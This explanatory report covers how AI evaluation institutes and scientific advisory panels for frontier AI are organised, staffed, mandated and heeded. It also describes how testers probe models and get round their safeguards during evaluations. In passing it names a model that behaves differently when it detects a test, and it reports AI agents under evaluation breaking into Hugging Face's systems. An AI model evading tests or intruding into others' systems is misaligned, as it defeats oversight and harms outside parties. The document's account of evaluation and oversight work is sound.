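# Scientific advisory bodies for frontier AI evaluation: how they are organised, funded, staffed and heeded

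## What scientific advisory bodies and AI evaluation institutes do

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts whom a government or an international organisation appoints to assess evidence and advise decision-makers, but not to make decisions. Governments have relied on such bodies for decades in climate policy, medicines, food, nuclear safety and measurement. An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests AI models, especially frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes only in November 2023, and ten jurisdictions now take part in an international network of such institutes.

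AI evaluation institutes run tests to produce new results, while scientific advisory bodies assess results from any source and tell a minister or regulator what they mean.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Food law illustrates the difference between advice and decision. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment that manufacturers long put in chewing gum, sweets and icing. In May 2021, scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's advisory body on risks in food, concluded that they could no longer consider it safe to eat because they could not rule out that its particles damage DNA. EFSA cannot ban anything, so the decision fell to the European Commission and the member states, whose ban on the pigment in food took effect in 2022. They still allowed it in medicines, where it coats many pills, after the EU's medicines agency warned that replacing it hastily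 could cause shortages. The toxicology was the same in both cases, but the consequences of a ban were different, and toxicologists cannot decide from their data whether those consequences are acceptable.

Specialists call the first step risk assessment and the second risk management. The two are harder to separate than the terms suggest. EFSA's scientists had a doubt they could not dismiss, and how much doubt should count against a product is partly a question of values. Britain's food regulator considered EFSA's opinion and kept the pigment legal in Great Britain.

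The same distinction between measuring and deciding applies to AI testing. Evaluators can measure whether a model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack, but someone with authority has to decide whether a firm may release that model, and with what safeguards.

### What happens in a test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. Britain's AI Security Institute set out its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote before the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

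Institute staff start work before they have the model, because a firm about to release one may leave very little time for testing. They first describe a pathway to harm, which sets out who might misuse a model, for what purpose, and which ability would make the difference, and then build tasks from it. They also write down the methods, the scoring rules and the outline of the final report, and have reviewers approve them in advance, a practice that scientists call preregistration.

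The institute then asks the developer for the version of the model that the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can distinguish the model's underlying ability from the effect of its safeguards. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar material. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* in May 2026 that developers frequently hand over models with reduced safeguards or none.

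Testers next try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model may answer a bare question poorly but do the same task well with better instructions. So testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as temperature (which governs how varied the outputs are), train the model further on similar tasks, and look for ways round its safeguards. They also build "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools such as internet access or queries it repeatedly and processes the answers. If testers do too little of this, they understate what a determined user could achieve. They can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the tasks they later score, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. It conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have drawn out a model's performance to the upper limit of its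 ability.

The tests themselves range from cheap to laborious:

- Automated question sets cover many subjects in a few days.
- In "capture the flag" exercises, a model working as an agent, which means that it takes a series of actions by itself, has to find an item hidden in a target computer system.
- In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, either step by step through a fixed scenario or towards an open goal such as making a lot of money.
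- In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine.

The institute planned to use these in tiers. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report, and supports only weak conclusions. If staff find something worrying, they move to a standard round, which adds tailored elicitation and some expert probing and takes another week or two. A large jump in ability calls for an elevated round of several weeks.

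Scoring is easy when a task has one right answer. For open-ended answers, the institute has a second language model mark them using a scheme written by subject experts, then checks its marks against those of human experts. Staff compare the score with a baseline from people or other models, since a score means little on its own. The institute reports the results to the developer, ideally before release, so that the developer can fix weak safeguards. It also uses the results to inform its own government. The institute had not yet worked out how much to tell a developer when a finding touches national security.

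A test from late 2026 shows how quickly such work becomes outdated. The British institute had spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Two OpenAI models solved it, which the institute said happened the first time it used the test. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it had seen new behaviour that made it think the models could do more. But the network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show how either model would fare against a company with a security team on watch.

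The institute had begun to define capability thresholds, which are abilities that should trigger countermeasures once testing reveals them. It also held that the science of testing was too immature for anyone to certify a system as safe based on test results.

### Legal powers and voluntary access

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the earliest institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan. They found that all three were technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers, so they could not compel firms to do anything.

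The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because it enforces the law as well as doing much of what an institute does. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

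CAISI evaluates models under agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and these were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give the center the permanent legal standing it lacked, but none had passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

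Britain's position is more exposed, because the firms whose models it most wants to test are American. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The following month Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would have early access after all. When reporters pressed him on how long that would last, he replied that a country that relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute therefore needs the consent of the firms and, in practice, the tolerance of the US government.

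### The international network

Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a close equivalent by October 2024. The following month, the United States convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network, since renamed, has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and Kenya, the only African member. Its membership has not changed since soon after the renaming, and the AI Security Institute (2026) lists the same ten in its account of a meeting in Seoul, held alongside that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

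In December 2025, members met in San Diego and the group was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the Network's task as building "shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised approaches" for measuring what advanced AI can do. The Network does not license models, but it has since published a first list of agreed testing practices.

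Members said the new name reflected their focus. The UK government cited evolving priorities and the need to keep pace with the technology, while the AI Security Institute cited strengthening the science behind evaluation. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the missing word. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", Tom's Hardware reported. NIST later removed the word from the name of its consortium of about 280 outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By November 2026 the American institute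 had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The work described here dates mostly from its time as CAISI.

The official explanation and the sceptical one are compatible. One member of the Network is a regulator and another belongs to a government that distrusts regulation. They can agree far more easily on how to measure a model than on what to do with the results, so a name that mentions only measurement suits them both. The work has also changed less than the label. Tom's Hardware judged that CAISI was still testing for much the same cyber, biological and chemical dangers as its predecessor. But members do not all take part for the same reasons. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists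 among the US aims practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

China has frontier developers of its own but is not a member of the Network, and neither the British nor the American government gave a reason when it announced the new name or the first joint findings. In 2024 the nearest Chinese equivalent was a Chinese AI Safety Network. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and too little published information to say much about it. China seems unlikely to be invited to join the ten-member Network as long as the United States treats it as a counterweight to authoritarian states. Whatever the scientific quality of the methods the ten members agree on, China will have had no part in developing them.

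### Why the institutes need outside advice

AI evaluation institutes employ many scientists but can still use outside advice, because experts have not settled on how to test AI. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report of November 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. His example was an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the final booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. The AI Security Institute listed other open questions, including whether cheap automated tests predict the results of expensive ones, and whether testers should prefer narrow tasks or long, realistic ones. An institute can choose methods for its own laboratory but cannot make them the accepted standard, and a panel with no method of its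 own to defend is better placed to compare the options.

The British institute has relied on outside experts to help decide what to test. It chose which risks to treat as critical by drawing on the interim edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a survey of published research by an international group of scientists.

Institutes also depend on the firms for access to models, so staff who publish a harsh finding may fear losing access to the next model. Outsiders may suspect that this fear influenced a finding even when it did not. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that the first institutes' closeness to industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality. This concern about incentives applies even if no institute has ever softened a finding. Outside advisers who want nothing from the firms can examine how an institute reached its finding and judge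 whether the evidence supports it.

Much of the information other governments would need to check a result is not public, since it includes commercial secrets, unpublished tests and instructions for getting dangerous help out of a model. Even within the British institute, staff see such material only if their role requires it. A government without access to the model has to take the finding on trust, and recent events in Washington have made that harder. The Associated Press found that the US center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking about the halt in publication in August. Two former officials also said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. This account is less well attested and deserves some caution, because neither official was named. Critics feared that findings might be altered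 or muted to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, has proposed linking the institutes' work with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers from many regions. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she argued that this would let many countries outside the institutes' membership help define what testers measure and how. The link would not directly affect access to models or how quickly results are released.

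### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Advice can fail even when the science is good. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues (2003) traced why some scientific work on environment and development influences decisions, and other work does not, to three qualities. Credibility is the soundness of the evidence and arguments. Relevance, which they called "salience", is whether the work answers the decision-maker's actual question in time to be useful. Legitimacy is whether the people with a stake in the outcome see the process as unbiased and fair to opposing views and interests.

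These are useful tests for any advisory body, partly because a body can pass two and still fail. A flawless study cannot influence a vote that has already taken place. Even a sound and timely study may change nothing if half of its readers believe that an interested party chose the authors. Legitimacy is also the test that a body cannot pass by its own efforts alone, because it depends on how others judge the process.

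Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality often weaken another. Suppose a firm intends to release a model in two weeks. The British institute's light round would just fit, giving the government a result before the release, but with low accuracy and little assurance that testers had found the model's best performance. The elevated round would give a far more credible result, but several weeks too late. The firm's own engineers could help because they know the model best, and the institute does want regular technical discussions with them. But the more they help, the more reason a sceptical foreign government has to doubt that the assessment is independent. The institute could address that objection by sending its draft to all ten members of the Network for comment, but it would then miss the release date.

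Planning can reduce this conflict. With preregistration, arguments about method take place before the testing period begins. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the one due for release. This would give it more time but raise a new scientific question about how similar the two models need to be.

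## What the body is asked, by whom, and how often it reports

An advisory body's work begins with a commission from a government, regulator or international organisation, which sets the question, the form of the answer and the deadline. The commission also determines whether the experts may raise questions of their own. A panel that has to survey a whole field every year will struggle to tell a regulator within a week whether a particular model is dangerous, however able its members are.

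### Four kinds of output

A synthesis report assesses the published evidence on a whole field. The best-known ones come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its scientists rely on peer-reviewed research and work in groups on the physical climate, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit climate change. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) estimates that the process takes five to seven years. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary, which makes it awkward for those governments to dispute its facts later in negotiations.

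A case opinion is advice on one product, model or application. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants help deciding on a medicine, it consults an advisory committee of outside specialists. FDA staff write the questions. The committee hears from the company and the agency's reviewers, debates in public, usually votes, and often finishes in a day. The European Food Safety Authority's opinion on titanium dioxide was also a case opinion, but it took much longer.

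Some bodies agree on test methods. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, which the UN's food and health agencies have run since 1956, is best known for estimating how much of an additive people can safely eat every day. It also publishes purity specifications, with laboratory methods for checking them, so that chemists for an exporter and an importer can test the same shipment and expect the same result.

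Scientists advising in an emergency have to respond within days, using whatever data exist. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) meets only when the government activates it, and its membership changes with the crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic it met roughly a hundred times in about two years and revised its estimates as hospitals and laboratories reported new figures.

It is hard for one body to do all this well. Laboratories need a test method to stay the same long enough to compare results over time, while emergency advisers should change their minds as soon as the data change. A synthesis report has to be complete, but a drug regulator with a decision due next month would rather have a clear answer about one drug.

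### Who may put the question

The client usually decides what the body is asked. The IPCC's member governments agree on the outline of each report before the scientists start writing. Pouget and colleagues report that member states also help set the objectives and scope of each assessment at the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, where working groups form and dissolve according to demand. FDA committees answer the FDA's questions. The food additives committee works from a priority list that governments draw up through Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body.

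This control over the questions helps make advice relevant, because the people who will use the answer have said what they need. It also creates blind spots. For example, a regulator might ask a panel whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. While reading the test records, the members may notice that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, which could undermine every result they are reviewing. If they may answer only the question they were asked, that observation has no obvious place in their advice. A regulator can also avoid bad news by not asking questions that might reveal it.

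A panel that can choose its own questions avoids this problem, but its members may spend months on a subject on which nobody is about to make a decision. Firms may also complain that the panel has singled them out. In the main AI bodies, governments set the broad subject and the experts have some freedom within it.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British government commissioned a "state of the science" report to give governments a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Pouget and colleagues noted that Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control, and that the first mandate ran for only one year.

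The timetable has followed the calendar of international AI summits. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026 before one in India. Two shorter "Key Updates" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* appeared between the full editions. The October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

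The second edition has a narrower scope than the first, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) confined it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They chose this focus because uncertainty is high there, which makes careful analysis especially useful, and because a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN panel. They make no specific policy recommendations.

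The International AI Safety Report has no guaranteed future. The British government commissioned the second edition as well as the first, according to a release from the chair's office, but neither a summit mandate nor a national commission obliges anyone to produce a third. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible permanent hosts, which they considered plausible but imperfect. They saw the network of AI safety institutes as the logical successor, though it faced institutional uncertainty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had weaker funding.

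### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It may also write thematic briefs on any issue it considers pressing, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its members present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states that the same resolution established. The panel may not set rules or prescribe policy.

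The panel had little time to prepare its first report. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, they first met on 3 March, and the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that the members had about three months, in which they held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings. According to the FAQ, the panel was to present an "inaugural annual report" in Geneva, but it delivered a preliminary one. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

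Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN copy the IPCC, with governments and scientists writing a broad report together over several years, while a separate body covered advanced AI every year. They warned that a scientist-led panel under the UN might dilute the attention to risk and still not win the political acceptance that comes from involving governments in the drafting. The General Assembly nevertheless chose a scientist-led panel with an annual report. One cycle is too little to test the warning. The two global reports now appear at much the same pace and differ mainly in scope. Bengio leads both, co-chairing the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

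### The EU Scientific Panel

The European Commission established the EU's panel under Article 68 of the AI Act to advise regulators, namely the EU AI Office and national authorities. It announced the 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms, on 1 June 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the panel's tasks under Article 68. The experts help develop tools and methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They advise on which models to class as posing "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties for the developer. They also support national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, when asked.

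The panel can raise a matter without a request only when its members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. They can then send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The panel's listed tasks don't include a periodic report, so how often it reports depends on the AI Office's caseload and on events. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, on how well humans can monitor models, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

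Of these three bodies, only the EU Scientific Panel has a clear mandate for opinions on individual cases and for test methods, which are what an evaluation institute most needs from outside advisers. An institute can learn from a synthesis that a danger deserves attention, but not how many attempts to give a model at a task. The closest international equivalent of the food additives committee's laboratory methods is the Network's list of agreed testing practices, which comes from the institutes themselves. Emergency advice is not the main job of any of the three bodies, although the UN and EU panels both had to respond to an emergency within months of their appointment.

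### Keeping up with the models

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was out of date by the time it was published. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which showed that progress might be continuing at a high rate or even accelerating. Bengio thought the results could have profound implications for AI risks, and he added a note explaining that the report's risk assessments "should be read with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since the writing ended. He also cited R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were bringing costs down.

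The report still had value after the episode. The note withdrew none of its conclusions, and descriptions of how criminals misuse AI go out of date more slowly than statements about what the best model can do, which go out of date very fast. Models released in early 2024 correctly answered less than 5 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across more than 100 fields. Bengio and colleagues reported in their October update that the best models managed about 26 per cent by August 2025.

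The UN Panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If either rate held, task length would grow roughly as follows while a body prepared its advice, depending on how often it reports.

| Interval | Example | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
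| Two weeks | The British institute's light round of tests | 5% | 8% |
| Three months | The UN Panel's preliminary report | 35% | 68% |
| One year | An annual synthesis report | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Five years | A short IPCC cycle | about 380 times | about 33,000 times |

The last row is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether such a trend can continue for five years, and longer software tasks do not translate directly into greater danger. But it suggests that the IPCC's timetable would be too slow to be useful for describing the current abilities of AI models. Even the special reports the IPCC writes between its main assessments would be too slow. Governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and received it in October 2018. An annual report is acceptable for explaining kinds of risk and the state of safeguards, but readers who want to know what this month's models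 can do need test results from an institute.

Bengio drew a similar conclusion in the foreword to the October update, writing that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, since significant changes can take months or sometimes weeks. His solution was to publish updates, which the writers could finish between full editions because each covered only part of the field.

The UN Panel used its power to write thematic briefs in the same way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel had planned briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, but had left room for others. Its first brief, published on 21 September, about ten weeks after the breach, was on AI agents and the loss of human control. Bengio said in the United Nations' press release about the brief, *Key Risk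 Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

The panel issued the brief in the week world leaders were gathering in New York, which gave it the best chance of being read but meant releasing it as an "advance unedited version". According to the release, the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. That caution is right so soon after the event. The release went further and described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", even though it also called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. One breach can show that a safeguard failed, but the broader claim needs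 support from the wider research that the brief also drew on, and critics need more time to examine it.

Full editions of the International AI Safety Report go through more checking than its updates. Outside specialists read early drafts. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then comment on a complete draft. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues named 30 civil-society organisations, 18 companies and dozens of individuals as reviewers. The acknowledgements in the October update list five people who gave feedback, and those in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* list three. The real gap is probably smaller, because the governments' nominees also commented on the October update and the Australian Government's *First key update* (2025) lists four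 Australian organisations as contributors. But a full review takes months, so a body that publishes every few months cannot give one to every text.

Frequent publication also takes up experts' time. More than 60 virtual meetings in three months is between four and five a week, for people who mostly have other jobs. The bodies also draw on the same limited pool of suitable experts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU Scientific Panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advise him on the report and sit on the UN Panel, while Charlotte Stix and Maksym Andriushchenko write for the report and sit on the EU's panel. If all three bodies respond to the same incident, some of these people will have to do the work two or three times.

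The sensible compromise is to use short updates and full reviews for different purposes. A short update can record what has changed and which earlier statements no longer hold, and the writers can produce it quickly because the facts are few and easy to check. Judgements about how serious a whole class of risk has become should wait for the full review, unless a government must decide sooner. In that case the experts should label their judgement as emergency advice, so that readers know how little checking it has had.

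### Where mandates fail

Some requests are too broad to answer. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which covers nearly everything outside the military. The members divided this into seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and wrote that they had not tried to consider the full scope. They found insufficient evidence on several subjects of great interest to governments. They could not say with confidence whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how AI will affect jobs. They counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but found little evidence of how well these work in practice.

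Such answers are honest and help research funders decide where to spend money, but they are much less useful to a minister who has to choose a policy. Both global bodies can narrow the question. Bengio's team cut the scope of its second report, and the UN Panel can narrow the scope of each brief. The political difficulty, as Pouget and colleagues pointed out, is that countries more worried about missing the economic benefits of AI than about its dangers may see a report on frontier risks as someone else's agenda. The Irish representative on the first report's advisory panel objected that the interim version's general tone was "excessively negative", which is partly a complaint that the report was commissioned to cover only risks.

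A mandate can also present a policy question as a scientific one. The FDA often asks its committees to vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members can estimate how many patients will improve and how many will have a heart attack, but weighing one against the other is risk management. British ministers did something similar when they said they were "following the science" during the pandemic. SAGE could estimate how closing schools would affect infections, but the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for deciding whether the fall in infections justified the lost schooling.

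The UN Panel's report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, but in the governance chapter its members wrote that a balanced approach would combine binding law with voluntary measures. They also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between AI firms, governments and scientists. Both ideas may well be good, but no experiment could establish them, and the UN coordinates the panel's secretariat. A government that distrusts the UN therefore now has an excuse to discount the scientific chapters as well.

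The EU Scientific Panel will face a harder version of the question when it advises on systemic risk. Part of the legal test can be measured, because the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission can also classify a model below that figure as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Experts can compare what two models can do, but they need the Commission to say which differences matter for the law. A well-drafted request would ask them how the models compare and how sure they are, and leave the legal classification to the Commission.

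A mandate can also exclude subjects. Resolution 79/325 confines the UN Panel to "the non-military domain", so its preliminary report leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to the extent that it concerns the military. This boundary is awkward because the same model could help a terrorist group or an army develop a pathogen. The panel may assess only the danger from terrorists, which it listed among the questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

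Excluding military AI probably helped the resolution pass by consensus, since few governments would let an international panel examine their weapons programmes. The EU Scientific Panel does not cover military AI either, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A body free to study military AI would still learn little if it relied on published research, as the International AI Safety Report does, because armed forces keep secret most of what they know about their own AI systems.

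## Who sits on the body and who can remove them

Selection of members usually begins with an open call for applications or with nominations from governments. Officials assess the candidates against published criteria and ask about their outside interests. A minister, a commission or an assembly then appoints the members for a fixed term. Good rules also specify in advance who may end an appointment early and for what reasons.

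### From application to appointment

Britain invited governments to nominate members of an expert advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists their choices. Canada nominated its chief science advisor and Brazil a university professor, but France nominated its national coordinator for AI, and the EU an adviser from its AI Office. Nomination is quick, and a government is more likely to read a report that its nominee has worked on, but some nominees also work on policies that the evidence may not support.

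The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It says it received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the panel's 40 seats. Under the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. He could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same organisation, and no UN employees. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates.

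Secretary-General António Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted on them eight days later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American representative, who had requested the recorded vote, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that her government also called the UN's selection of members nontransparent.

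Governments had to accept or reject the list as a whole. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a senior post at a state-owned bank. It could not vote against him alone, so it abstained on all 40. Voting on the whole list protects individual scientists from political vetoes, but it also gives governments no way to act on a well-founded objection to one person.

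In the EU, the Commission chooses and appoints the members. Its call for applications opened on 16 June 2025, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) announced, and closed on 14 September. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. Qualified applicants who were not appointed went on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves. The members recommend their own chair and vice-chair, but the Commission appoints them.

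The main rules of the two panels compare as follows. The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

| | UN Panel | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 40 | 60 |
| Appointment | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | European Commission |
| Nationality | At most two per country | One to three per EU or EEA country, if suitable candidates apply; at least four-fifths of all members from these countries |
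| Employer | At most two per organisation; no UN staff | No employees of AI providers, and no contracts with them that could affect independence |
| Declarations of interest | Compulsory; none in the July 2026 report | Compulsory and public |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Early removal | No rule in the founding resolution | By the Commission, on listed grounds |

### Passports and employers

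Both panels limit the number of members from one country, which makes it easier for governments to accept the result. But the limits apply to members' nationality and not to where their employers are based, so they do not restrict one country's commercial interests. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four members of the UN panel with primary posts at big American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists none of them as American. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind appears under France, Maximilian Nickel of Meta under Germany, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce under Italy and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft under Ethiopia. The two Americans on the panel are university professors. The limit of two members per organisation does not prevent this, because each of the four works for a different company. A cap on members from the AI industry as a whole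 would have addressed the problem, but the resolution does not contain one.

The EU's quotas are more detailed. According to the nationalities published by the European Commission, 49 of the 60 members come from EU or EEA countries, one more than the minimum, and all 27 member states have at least one. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, blamed the quotas on pressure from member states. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have someone fully prepared for work on frontier AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exception in its rules, which lets it leave a country out if no suitable candidate applies or if the panel would otherwise lack expertise. Both countries got a member, but the published list does not name the candidates whom the quotas displaced, so it cannot show whether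 he was right to worry.

The EU rules set no limit per institution. Three members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong to one research centre at the University of Cambridge, and two others used to. The UN's limit would have excluded one of the three current Cambridge members. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany has announced that three of its researchers were also selected. The three from Cambridge and the three from Max Planck hold six different nationalities, so the national quotas did nothing to spread their seats among institutions.

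Colleagues may share assumptions about which risks matter most even if they share no financial interest. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the report gave prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members. Without questioning anyone's integrity, they objected that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking came from the evidence or from the choice of members. The same question could arise in the EU, where one panel member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI (CAIS, 2026). A panel can reduce this problem by including people who disagree, but a ban on shareholdings would not affect it.

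### What members must declare

The EU's declaration form covers the previous five years. Applicants list jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies, and positions in which they defended an opinion on AI for an organisation. They list research funding for themselves and their employer, which matters because companies often fund a university department instead of a named researcher. They also report patents, relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child, and any current investment above €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work.

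Commission staff decide whether a declared interest could reasonably appear to compromise an expert's judgement. If so, they can refuse the appointment, or appoint the expert but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting tasks or votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations but tells search engines not to list them, so a web search for an expert's name may not find the form.

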